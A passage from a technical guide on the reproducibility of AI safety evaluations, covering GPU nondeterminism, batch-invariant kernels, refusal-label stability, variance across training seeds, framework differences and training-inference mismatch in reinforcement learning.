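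Batch-invariant kernels split each sum the same way at every batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization, which rescales the values inside the model. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this approach.

No fixed way of splitting is fastest for every batch size, and estimates of the slowdown differ widely. Thinking Machines reported about 20% for matrix multiplication. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a peak of 194 trillion operations per second for an invariant matrix multiplication, against 527 trillion for NVIDIA's standard one. *CoRun* (2026) found that invariant normalization took 2 to 6 times as long as the standard version, and that invariant matrix multiplication took up to 36 times as long.

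Those slowdowns are for single operations. For a whole server, *LLM-42* reports that speed fell from 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests to about 415 after adding one request that needed deterministic results, because the entire batch then had to use the slower kernels. A company with many users would notice that slowdown, but someone rescoring two models hardly would. At 300 tokens per answer, 440 answers would take about 5 minutes at the lower speed and just under 3 at the higher one.

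Other designs add less overhead on busy servers. *LLM-42* generates text with the ordinary kernels, regularly recomputes it in batches of a fixed shape, and returns to the last verified token if the results differ. *CoRun* fills each batch to a fixed shape so the ordinary kernels always split their sums the same way.

Invariant kernels give identical results only if they receive identical inputs. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and the cache determine which tokens, positions and stored intermediate results reach the kernels, so an error in either can change an answer even when every kernel is invariant. For a small evaluation, it is simpler to send one request at a time to an unshared GPU. Each batch then contains one request, and the standard kernels usually repeat their results exactly on the same device.

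### Making two types of GPU agree

Two GPU architectures can give different results even with batch-invariant kernels. The best way to split a sum depends on the chip, and software often tries several ways and keeps the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and the search chose the same kernel settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes.

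Even with a fixed split, results can differ between GPUs because of their tensor cores, the circuits built for matrix multiplication. NVIDIA doesn't document how tensor cores round intermediate results, and the rounding differs between generations. When the same kernel ran on tensor cores with the same inputs, the A100 and L40S results matched for all nine shapes, but the H100 results differed from both for every shape.

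The paper, from September 2026, proposes a set of kernels called ReproFuse that follows four rules:

- It avoids the tensor cores. All sums use the GPU's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which follows a published standard that specifies every bit of the result.
- It never searches for the fastest settings. The shape of the matrices alone determines the kernel's settings, so every GPU uses the same ones.
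- It cuts long sums into fixed segments and adds the partial sums in a fixed order. When the researchers let the segments combine in whatever order they finished, most test cases gave 50 different results in 50 runs.
- It ignores the batch size when it splits a sum, for batches of up to 64 requests.

ReproFuse builds on LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores the weights in bfloat16 but computes in float32. LayerCast writes a full 32-bit copy of each weight matrix to memory before using it. ReproFuse instead converts small blocks of the matrix inside the chip, which halves the weight data it has to read.

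The researchers compared LayerCast and ReproFuse with plain bfloat16, using three models and four benchmarks on the three GPUs. With plain bfloat16, between 31% and 100% of the answers differed between at least two GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, at most 0.51% differed. With ReproFuse, none differed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and 0.08% differed in the other, where a single problem got different text but the same final answer. That difference came from the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse doesn't replace.

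ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but without the speed of the tensor cores. The same kernel running in TF32 took less than half the time for a typical multiplication during generation, and less than a fifth during prompt processing. The tests covered only NVIDIA GPUs, and the researchers call getting matching results on different manufacturers' chips an open problem.

ReproFuse may not reproduce the answers in a paper if the researchers used ordinary bfloat16, because ReproFuse computes in a different precision. It is more useful when two groups agree in advance to use it.

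Some differences that seem to come from hardware have other causes. One Llama model's prompt template inserts the current date, so runs before and after midnight receive different prompts. The ReproFuse researchers found that the change of date alone could make about 38% of the answers differ between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed, and they fixed the date for all reported tests.

### How often refusals change

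Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and general knowledge questions, but Kadadekar (2026) tested refusals directly in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. Other groups need to confirm the paper's exact rates, because it is a single-author workshop paper and only one reviewer checked the changed answers.

The first experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, at temperature zero. Each prompt ran under two or more serving conditions, such as alone and in a batch of up to 32, and a program compared the labels. Some prompts tested safety, with harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about social bias. Others tested capability, with questions about general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. The capability prompts served as controls, because a change that affects both kinds equally is probably just general instability.

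Across 31,410 scored rows, 0.51% of the safety labels changed, against 0.14% of the capability labels. The reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. The others were errors by the scoring program, which could, for example, misclassify a reworded refusal. Kadadekar estimates a corrected safety rate of about 0.16%. This is close to the uncorrected capability rate, so most of the apparent excess in safety changes may have come from scoring errors.

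A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. This rate had no detectable connection with the type of safety training, although 15 models are too few to rule one out. It correlated much more strongly (0.91) with the share of answers whose text changed at all. The labels came from automatic pattern matching, so some of the changes may be false. If the same proportion were false as in the first experiment, the highest rate would fall from 2.39% to about 0.6%.

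The direction of the changes wasn't consistent either. Among the 15 models, 159 answers went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate test of whether the content of the other requests in the batch matters, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers, but there was no detectable effect on the overall rate. That test could detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, or about 21 answers out of 440, so it can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the gap in the running example. Only 22% of cases had logs confirming that the requests shared a batch.

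The final experiment tested whether the kernels were responsible. On an H100, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before, first with vLLM's standard kernels and then with its batch-invariant ones. Twenty-two labels changed with the standard kernels, and no labels or text changed with the batch-invariant ones. All 55 prompts had already proved unstable, so 22 in 55 does not estimate how often refusals change in general. The result is good evidence that the kernels caused these changes, at least for small models on this software and GPU.

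### What this means for a test of 440 requests

At a rate of 0.16%, changing the batch size would alter fewer than one of 440 labels. At 2.39% it would alter ten or eleven, which is 2.4 percentage points if all the changes go in the same direction, though they usually won't. In the proportions Kadadekar found across the 15 models, about seven of ten changes would be towards refusal and three towards compliance, so the harmfulness score would fall by about four answers.

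The gap in the running example is 22 answers. If both models were as unstable as the worst of the 15, and every change raised the new method's score or lowered the baseline's, about 21 labels would change. Even in this very unlikely case, the new method would still be ahead by one answer, so a different batch size alone probably wouldn't reverse the comparison.

Refusal labels may change more often between GPUs than between batches. The refusal experiments compared batches on the same hardware, and they used float16, which rounds more finely than bfloat16. In the ReproFuse researchers' tests with plain bfloat16, at most 25% of answers differed between repeated runs on one GPU, while 31% to 100% differed between GPUs. These experiments don't show how large the difference would be for refusal labels.

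Even a low rate matters when a claim depends on a few answers. If two models are only three answers apart, a change of server could reverse their order. SORRY-Bench has ten requests per category of harm, so one changed label moves a category's score by 10 points. A single changed answer can also disprove a claim that a model never gives a certain kind of help.

### Checking a comparison on another system

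Both models should run under the same serving conditions, and the report should state them: the type and number of GPUs, the version of the serving software, the numerical precision, the batch size and any date in the prompt. Running each model twice under identical conditions shows how many labels vary between runs. Researchers can then change one thing at a time, such as the batch size or the type of GPU. Kadadekar recommends testing the effect of weight compression before testing that of batching, because compression had much larger effects in related experiments. A test meant to judge a deployed system should use that system's batch settings and kernels, because a result from single requests may not apply to it.

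The same runs should include some ordinary capability questions. If 2% of the safety labels and 2% of the capability labels change, the model is probably unstable in general. If only the safety labels change, the refusals themselves may be fragile. Counting the answers whose text changed at all is also useful, because it doesn't require a judge and a high count suggests that labels may change too.

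Finally, someone should read every answer whose label changed, without knowing which system produced it. A test with 440 requests will often produce only a few such answers. Most may be scoring errors, as Kadadekar's reviewer found for 46 of the 63. The report should give the number of changes before and after this check.

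## Repeating the training with different random seeds

The checks so far don't retrain the two models, so they can't show whether another training run would have given a different score. Training several models with each method on the same machine shows how much the scores vary by chance.

### What a seed changes in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning goes through the training examples in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch. Each adjustment depends on the weights at that moment, so a seed that changes the order of the batches also changes the final weights. The seed can also affect the starting values. Many researchers use LoRA, a technique that needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Some of the adapter's starting values are random. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning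 in Open-Weight Models* (2026), for instance, uses each seed to set both the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, and uses the same training data for all five seeds.

The data have to stay the same because small changes to them can have large effects of their own. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely, is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

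If the training has several stages, researchers also have to decide which stage to restart from with each new seed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ran two stages with three seeds and measured refusals after each stage. One model can end up refusing more than another because it refused more before the last stage or because its refusals fell less during that stage. Changing only the last stage's seed would miss any variation from the earlier stage.

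A group should train with several seeds on one stack before testing another. Suppose it retrains the new method once on a different GPU and gets 0.74 instead of 0.70. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 between seeds, the seed alone could explain this difference, since two runs on the same machine would differ by about 0.045 on average. The group needs to know this spread before it can attribute a difference to the new stack or to faulty hardware.

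### Five seeds on one type of GPU

Fraser and colleagues measured the spread for two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on two public sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each and leaving out questions about safety. They trained each of the four combinations with five different seeds. Each run went through the data five times (five epochs), and they saved a checkpoint after each epoch. In ten more runs, they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, for a total of 30 runs and 150 checkpoints.

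*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each training run as one observation and treats the run's checkpoints as repeated measurements of it. By that rule, the 150 results in the seed comparison aren't independent, and there are five observations for each combination of model and data.

Each checkpoint answered the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0, and again at 0.7 with random decoding. The widest range, from 0.73 to 0.82, came from the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly. Random decoding probably explains at most about a quarter of the variance between those five runs. If every answer were an independent draw with a 75% chance of being harmful, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.02, and five evaluations of one model would typically span about 0.05.

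Fraser and colleagues also tested individual models five times each at temperature 0.7. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the base models', enough that one lucky or unlucky evaluation could change a researcher's interpretation. The variation is larger in shorter tests. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a jailbreak test of 100 prompts with five generation seeds and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 percentage points for the same model.

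Fine-tuning made both open models substantially more harmful on both datasets with every seed, so the main finding held. Temperature had a smaller and less certain effect. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a closed model, became safer on average after fine-tuning, which Fraser and colleagues attribute to extra safety measures at OpenAI.

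All the open-model runs used an A100 GPU, so the results give the spread between seeds on only one type of hardware. They can't show how much variation a different GPU would add.

### The spread in safety training

Fraser and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning, so the spread for safety training could be different. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, made from 25 datasets with three pretraining seeds per dataset. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to write text. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This training combined supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with direct preference optimization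 (DPO), which teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

Chang and colleagues gave each of the 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 answers to every prompt, and measured how often the model failed to refuse. The standard deviation of this rate was 2.1 percentage points between safety training seeds and 2.7 between pretraining seeds. Their judge missed many refusals, putting the average non-refusal rate at 53% when a check against human labels suggested about 28%, so the spread in true refusals may differ from these figures.

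In smaller studies, some safety scores varied more between training runs than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three recipes and two seeds. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points at matching epochs, while the rate of needless refusals on XSTest differed by up to 8 points. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained one configuration of a safety method twice without fixing a seed, and the harm scores differed by 8 points before an attack and not at all after it. It measured refusals after the attack on only ten prompts, so two changed answers moved the refusal rate by 20 points.

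### When another seed reverses the order

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) found that which of two safety methods did better depended on the seed. They compared BECON, their training method for making a model resist later fine-tuning on harmful data, with an earlier method called RepNoise. After a simulated attack, a classifier counted unsafe answers to 699 malicious questions. With one seed, RepNoise beat BECON by 12 percentage points in one setting and by 25 in another. They then ran both settings with two more seeds. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

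| Attack setting and method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs, RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 epochs, BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

BECON did better than RepNoise with both new seeds in both settings, but this doesn't establish that it is the safer method. In the 20-epoch setting, BECON's average is 6.8 points lower, but RepNoise's results vary so much between runs that the difference has a standard error of about 8.6 points. In the other setting, the averages are less than a point apart.

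The choice of reruns also favours BECON. Nguyen and colleagues repeated two settings where BECON, their own method, had lost and none where it had won, although luck can explain a win as easily as a loss. RepNoise was ahead in two more settings, which they ran with only one seed.

RepNoise, the baseline here, had a spread roughly ten times BECON's or more. Repeating only the new method would not have shown this. *HARC* (2026) retrained its own method with three seeds but used only one for each baseline. Its conclusions held for all three seeds, but this design cannot show whether a baseline's single run was typical.

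### Stable totals and changed answers

Two runs can have nearly the same score and still fail on different requests. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) measured how much both scores and individual answers varied between seeds. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older model that sorts text into categories, on 13 language tasks, none of them about safety, with five seeds each. For every pair of runs, they calculated consistency, the share of test items on which the two runs gave the same answer.

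On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Accuracy stayed stable because almost as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In a test of 440 requests, 5% is 22 answers, the size of the gap in the running example. On some other tasks, both accuracy and individual answers were unstable. On COPA, a test of cause-and-effect reasoning, the standard deviation was 12.8 points and two runs disagreed on 32% of the items.

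Zhou and colleagues also illustrate the pattern with the MRPC task, but one of their figures for it must be wrong. They report an average accuracy of 90% and say that two runs were both correct on 52% of items. Two runs that are each correct on 90% of items must both be correct on at least 80%.

In safety training, changing the seed appears to leave the pattern of failures mostly intact. Chang and colleagues trained 150 models and found that, for two models from the same base model, failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 after a correction for random decoding. Claims about a particular attack were less stable, since the most successful of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 67% of pairs. A new seed may therefore change which attack appears most dangerous even if it barely changes the model's total failure rate.

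### What 440 requests can show

The running example has two separate sources of uncertainty, the choice of requests and the training runs. The 440 requests are a sample of all the harmful requests that someone could have written. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the 0.05 gap would be

√(0.75 × 0.25/440 + 0.70 × 0.30/440) ≈ 0.030.

The gap is only 1.7 times this error, which corresponds to the probability of about 10% given earlier.

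Pairing the two models' answers by request can reduce the standard error. Suppose the models got different labels on 60 requests. On 41 of these only the baseline gave harmful help, and on the other 19 only the new model did. The standard error then falls to about 0.017. If the models were equally safe, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 176 requests, and pairing would not reduce the error.

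Models trained from the same base model often fail on the same requests, so it is useful to pair them by base model when comparing two training methods. Pairing may help less when the methods differ a lot. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples for three of their base models, and the correlation between models trained from the same base on the old and new examples was 0.56.

### How many training runs the comparison needs

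Pairing makes the comparison of these two models more precise, but a claim about the two methods also has to account for variation between training runs. The running example has only one run per method, which isn't enough to estimate that variation, so we use the widest range from Fraser and colleagues, which is 0.09 across five runs. If results are normally distributed, five runs span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of 0.09/2.33, or about 0.039.

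With one run per method, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.039 × √2, or 0.055, which is larger than the 0.05 gap. If the methods were equally safe, about 36% of such comparisons would show a gap of at least 0.05 in either direction. If the new method were safer by 0.05, the baseline would still appear safer in 18% of comparisons.

A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. For a true gap *δ* and a standard deviation *σ* between runs, the number of runs per method is approximately

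*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*²/*δ*².

With *σ* = 0.039 and *δ* = 0.05, *n* is 9.5, so each method needs about ten runs. A t-test needs 11 because it estimates the spread from the runs themselves. The table gives the runs per method that a t-test needs for other gaps and for the smaller spread that Chang and colleagues measured.

| True gap | Standard deviation 0.021 | Standard deviation 0.039 |
|---|---|---|
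| 0.03 | 9 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 4 |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. RepNoise and BECON show that the spreads can be very different. The calculation also keeps the 440 requests and the judge fixed, so any judge error that favours one method will recur in every run.

The borrowed spread is uncertain, because a range of 0.09 in five runs is compatible with any standard deviation from about 0.02 to 0.11. A standard deviation of 0.11 would require about 70 runs per method. But 0.09 was the widest range that Fraser and colleagues found, so a typical spread is probably smaller. A pilot with a few runs of both methods on the actual model would give a better estimate.

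Three runs per method are common, but with a standard deviation of 0.039, they would detect a true gap of 0.05 only about 23% of the time. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own three-seed tests. For one pair of training methods, the test couldn't distinguish equal performance from a difference as large as the one the paper had found on a smaller model.

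### Why more requests can't replace more runs

Adding requests takes much less compute than training again, but it only reduces the uncertainty from the requests and the decoding. With one run per method and a standard deviation of 0.039, the 0.055 error from training would remain even if the test had a million requests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to its own experiments and does not count 200 evaluation questions as 200 independent training seeds.

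Chang and colleagues collected more than 64,000 answers from each model, which reduced the standard deviation from random decoding to 0.15 points. The standard deviation between safety training seeds was still 2.1 points, 14 times as large.

Pairing runs by seed may help a little. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compares conditions that share a seed. If the same seed gives both methods the same order of examples, and some orders tend to help or harm both, subtracting one score from the other removes part of the variation. If the two methods respond to the order in unrelated ways, pairing doesn't help.

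### When ten runs cost too much

Many groups that work with large models cannot do ten runs per method. Even in pretraining research, where a model's whole behaviour depends on the run, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters seldom use more than one seed. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, using about 15,000 A100 hours for each.

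Safety fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, and the objection is weak for small models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* used about 518 hours of GPU time on consumer graphics cards for about 1,094 cycles of data generation, fine-tuning and evaluation. At that rate, the 20 runs in our example would take about ten hours. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI between $17 and $38 for each run on GPT-4o mini, so 20 runs would have cost about $350 to $760.

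A group with a large model can repeat the comparison on a smaller one. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, did this with three seeds on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used single runs for two other models. However, the spread between seeds may change with model size. Most of the measurements here come from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how stable safety training is in much larger ones.

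Larger effects also need fewer runs. In *DACE*, the gains on the main safety measures were 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds, so three runs were enough to support them. *DACE* treats the ranking of its method and the rival on harmless requests and instruction following as noise. A few runs can also support a small gain if the spread is small. *RealGuard* (2026) claims gains of only 1 to 2 points for a model that screens for unsafe content, but its three runs per model size had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points, so chance in that model's own training is unlikely to explain the gains.

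When only a few runs are possible, the best way to use them depends on the claim being tested. Chang and colleagues calculated how precisely the average for one collection of pretraining data can be estimated from a few models. The standard error was 2.9 points with four safety training seeds on one base model and 2.4 points with one seed on each of two base models, though the uncertainty in these two figures overlaps. A second base model may therefore be more useful than several extra seeds for testing whether a method works across base models, but if the claim is about one base model, only more seeds on that model will help.

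Finally, researchers can limit the claim to the models they release. *RealGuard* does this for its competitor by treating the released model's score as fixed, so its tests show that the new method beats that model, but not that it beats every model the competing method would produce. In the running example, a paired test could support the claim that the released new model is safer than the released baseline, and this would require no retraining. This is enough for someone choosing between the two models, but someone who wants to train their own needs evidence about the methods, and one run of each provides very little.

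## Repeating the training in another framework or on other hardware

A group that repeats someone else's training usually uses a different type of GPU or a different training framework (the software that reads the examples, computes the gradients and updates the weights). Suppose such a group repeats the training with the new method from the running example and gets 0.76 instead of 0.70. Apart from the seed, the difference could arise because the frameworks round the same calculation differently or because they do different calculations.

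Rounding differences usually act like a change of seed. They alter each run slightly, and their effects should mostly average out over many runs. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because rounding there can bias the training. A difference in the calculation itself tends to shift every run in the same direction, so adding seeds won't remove the shift.

### How frameworks end up doing different calculations

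Two frameworks can follow every setting that a paper lists and still train differently, because papers rarely list everything. The usual places to look are:

- Loss masking. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each token of an example. One framework may count only the answer's tokens, while another also counts the request's, which trains the model to write harmful requests as well as to refuse them.
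- The chat template. The template and the tokenizer may each add a marker for the start of the text, so every example begins with two.
- Data shuffling. One framework may shuffle the examples by default and another may keep them in file order.
- Optimizer defaults. The common optimizer AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at each step, by an amount called weight decay. If a paper relied on its library's default of 0.01, a repeat in a library with a default of zero leaves this out.
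- Adapter placement. A LoRA adapter attaches to layers by name, and the names differ between models and libraries.
- Gradient averaging. Frameworks often split a batch into parts to save memory, and they can combine the parts in more than one way.

How a framework averages the loss matters for safety data, which often mix short refusals with long answers. Suppose a batch contains a 10-token refusal with an average loss of 2.0 per token and a 90-token answer with an average of 1.0. Averaging over all 100 tokens gives 1.1. A framework that averages each example separately and then averages the two results gets 1.5, and each refusal token counts nine times as much as each answer token.

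Faults like these rarely cause an error message. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Their paper, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, lists the faults and near misses from their pilot runs, including doubled start markers and adapters attached to the wrong layers. The adapter library raises an error only if every layer name fails to match, so a partly wrong list passes unnoticed. In each case the training finished and the numbers looked plausible. Some of the effects were large. At one seed, a short run trained separately differed by 5.5 percentage points from a checkpoint taken after the same amount of data in a longer run. Their software now records which layers the adapter covers and stops if a name doesn't match.

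### Finding where two frameworks diverge

It is better to compare the two frameworks on one batch before comparing final scores. By the end of training, thousands of small differences have built up, and it is impossible to tell from the scores whether a gap comes from rounding or from a different calculation. For the one-batch test, both frameworks should load the same weights file and run on one GPU in float32, with TF32 switched off and dropout (which randomly disables parts of the model during training) set to zero. If the method uses an adapter, its starting values should be copied from one framework to the other, since the same seed can give different random numbers on different hardware.

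1. Compare the inputs. Each framework should save the token numbers for one batch and the mask that marks which tokens count. These are whole numbers, so rounding can't affect them, and any mismatch is a real difference.
2. Compare the loss on that batch before updating any weights. A single float32 rounding changes a value by at most 6 parts in 100 million. The errors build up through the model's layers, but the two losses should still agree to several digits.
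3. Compare the gradients, layer by layer, before the optimizer uses them. If every layer differs by the same factor, the frameworks probably average differently. If some layers have no gradient in one framework, the adapter is probably in the wrong place.
4. Give both optimizers the same gradient and compare the weights after one step, which tests the learning rate, weight decay and gradient clipping.
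5. Train for perhaps 50 steps on saved batches in a fixed order. A sudden jump at one step suggests a scheduled change, such as the end of a learning-rate warm-up, while a tiny gap that grows gradually suggests rounding.

It is sometimes unclear whether rounding can explain a gap, especially in bfloat16, where one rounding can change a value by 0.4%. Repeating the comparison in float32 usually settles this. Float32 keeps 16 more binary digits, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of tens of thousands, while a gap caused by a wrong mask stays about the same size.

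The optimizer needs its own step because Adam and AdamW divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size. At the first update, the result is close to +1 or −1 for nearly every weight, so a gradient that is twice too large barely changes the updated weights. But rounding can have a disproportionate effect, because it may flip the sign of a gradient very close to zero and move that weight by a full update in the wrong direction.

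LoRA has a similar problem. It adds the product of two small matrices, *B* and *A*, to each original weight matrix, and *B* normally starts at zero. The gradient of *A* is a multiple of *B*, so it is also zero at the first step in both frameworks, even if one of them has an error in the code that computes it. Repeating the third check after a few updates avoids this problem.

The short run also needs a control. Two runs in the same framework, using different but equally correct kernels, show how fast rounding alone makes runs diverge. If the two frameworks diverge no faster, rounding is enough to explain the difference. The same steps work for comparing two accelerators under one framework, and computing the same batch in 64-bit arithmetic on a CPU can show which accelerator is closer to the exact answer.

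### What deterministic mode fixes

Deterministic mode makes a framework use only kernels that add numbers in the same order every time. With the same seed, data, software and machine, a second run should then give exactly the same weights.

Alderete and colleagues tested reproducibility with PyTorch on RTX 4090 graphics cards. With a fixed seed and the default kernels, training was not bitwise reproducible, whether they trained an adapter or all the weights. Deterministic mode made it bitwise reproducible and took no extra time for models of this size. But training in this mode diverged from training with the default kernels from the first steps, so switching it on later could not recover the results of the main experiment, which had used the default kernels. Someone who repeats the study can expect to reproduce the distribution of scores over the seeds but not the individual scores.

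Neither path is more correct. Deterministic kernels also round their results, but the same way every time, so a deterministic run is one sample from the spread of results across runs, much like a run with another seed.

Deterministic mode guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software, and it also reproduces mistakes such as a wrong mask or a misplaced adapter. It is most useful for debugging, because any change in the output must come from something the researchers changed or from a hardware fault.

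A single matching rerun doesn't prove that a stack is deterministic. When Alderete and colleagues updated their software, they retrained one model at one seed without deterministic mode. The retrained model reproduced the original probabilities exactly on every test item, although other reruns on the same stack had not matched. The match is good evidence that the update left that model's training unchanged. They checked the adapter runs only by comparing scores, so they could not have detected shifts smaller than about 6 points.

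### Comparing TRL with Unsloth

TRL and Unsloth are widely used libraries for fine-tuning language models. Unsloth replaces some standard operations with faster kernels. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built AlignTune, a toolkit that runs either library from the same configuration, and used it to compare the libraries in two experiments.

| | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
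| Method | DPO | GRPO |
| Model | Phi-2 | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Data | Pairs of better and worse answers | 1,000 grade-school math problems |
| Length | 500 steps | At most 200 steps |
| Precision | 4-bit weights | bfloat16 |
| Measures | Reward margin, win rate, preference accuracy | Accuracy |

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each request and is rewarded for those that score above the group's average. Unsloth trained 1.28 times as fast as TRL in the GRPO experiment. The paper describes the final results in both experiments as comparable and concludes that researchers can choose a library for speed without affecting comparisons between methods.

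The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. The configuration lists one seed for GRPO and the default for DPO, and the results don't show how much scores vary between runs. The comparable scores appear only in charts, and neither experiment measured refusals or harmful answers. Finding no clear difference also doesn't establish equivalence. Alderete and colleagues explain that to show equivalence, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference must then lie entirely within that margin.

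In the running example, the standard deviation between runs is 0.039. With one run in each library, the 90% interval extends about 0.09 on either side of the observed difference, so even identical scores would not show that the libraries are equivalent within a margin of 0.05. If the libraries really were equivalent, showing equivalence within that margin with 80% probability would take about 11 runs in each, and a margin of 0.02 would take about 65.

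AlignTune does address a practical problem. Importing Unsloth changes the shared Transformers library for every program in the same process, so a run meant to use only TRL may use Unsloth's kernels instead. Lyngkhoi and colleagues note that identical configurations can train differently depending on which library loads first. AlignTune blocks those changes when the user selects TRL. Lyngkhoi and colleagues report that the resulting runs matched runs in an environment without Unsloth, but they again give no numbers. Without AlignTune, researchers comparing the two libraries can avoid the problem by installing them in separate environments.

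### When one engine writes the answers and another trains on them

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Most systems generate the answers with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute the gradients with a separate trainer. Both programs load the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

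The gap between two engines' log-probabilities for the same token is usually tiny but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found gaps of nearly 1, meaning that one engine gave the token almost 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

This matters because the standard formula for the gradient assumes that the trainer's own probabilities produced the answers. If π is the trainer's distribution over answers *y* and *A*(*y*) is the advantage (the reward minus a reference level), the gradient is the average of

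*A*(*y*) × ∇ log π(*y*)

over answers drawn from π. In practice, the answers come from the inference engine's distribution μ, and the average comes out differently.

For example, suppose the next word begins either a refusal or a harmful answer, and both have an advantage of 1, so training should leave the model as it is. The trainer gives each word a probability of 0.5, but the inference engine gives the refusal 0.6 and the harmful answer 0.4. If one adjustable number controls the choice, ∇ log π is +0.5 for the refusal and −0.5 for the harmful answer. These cancel when weighted by the trainer's probabilities, but when weighted by the inference engine's they average 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the model learns to refuse more often even though the two advantages are equal. If both advantages were −1, it would learn to refuse less often.

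*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this part of the update the drift. Subtracting the average reward for each request, as GRPO does, doesn't remove the drift. Partway through an answer, the text so far already makes a good or bad ending more likely, so the expected advantage at that point isn't zero.

The zero-mismatch study tested whether the mismatch alone can ruin a run. It introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. VeXact shares the trainer's model code and uses batch-invariant kernels. The study trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. The vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280, and its reward on a separate validation set fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward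 kept rising and reached 0.534. A smaller model showed the same contrast.

The warning signs can come late. In one experiment with vLLM, the usual measure of how far the model had moved from its previous version stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. A group that repeats a safety method on another stack could therefore blame the method for a failure caused by the inference engine. None of these experiments trained a model for safety, so it is unclear how often this happens.

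### Correcting the mismatch

One correction multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight, π(*y*)/μ(*y*). In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.6 for the refusal and 0.5/0.4 for the harmful answer. The average becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which is the correct value.

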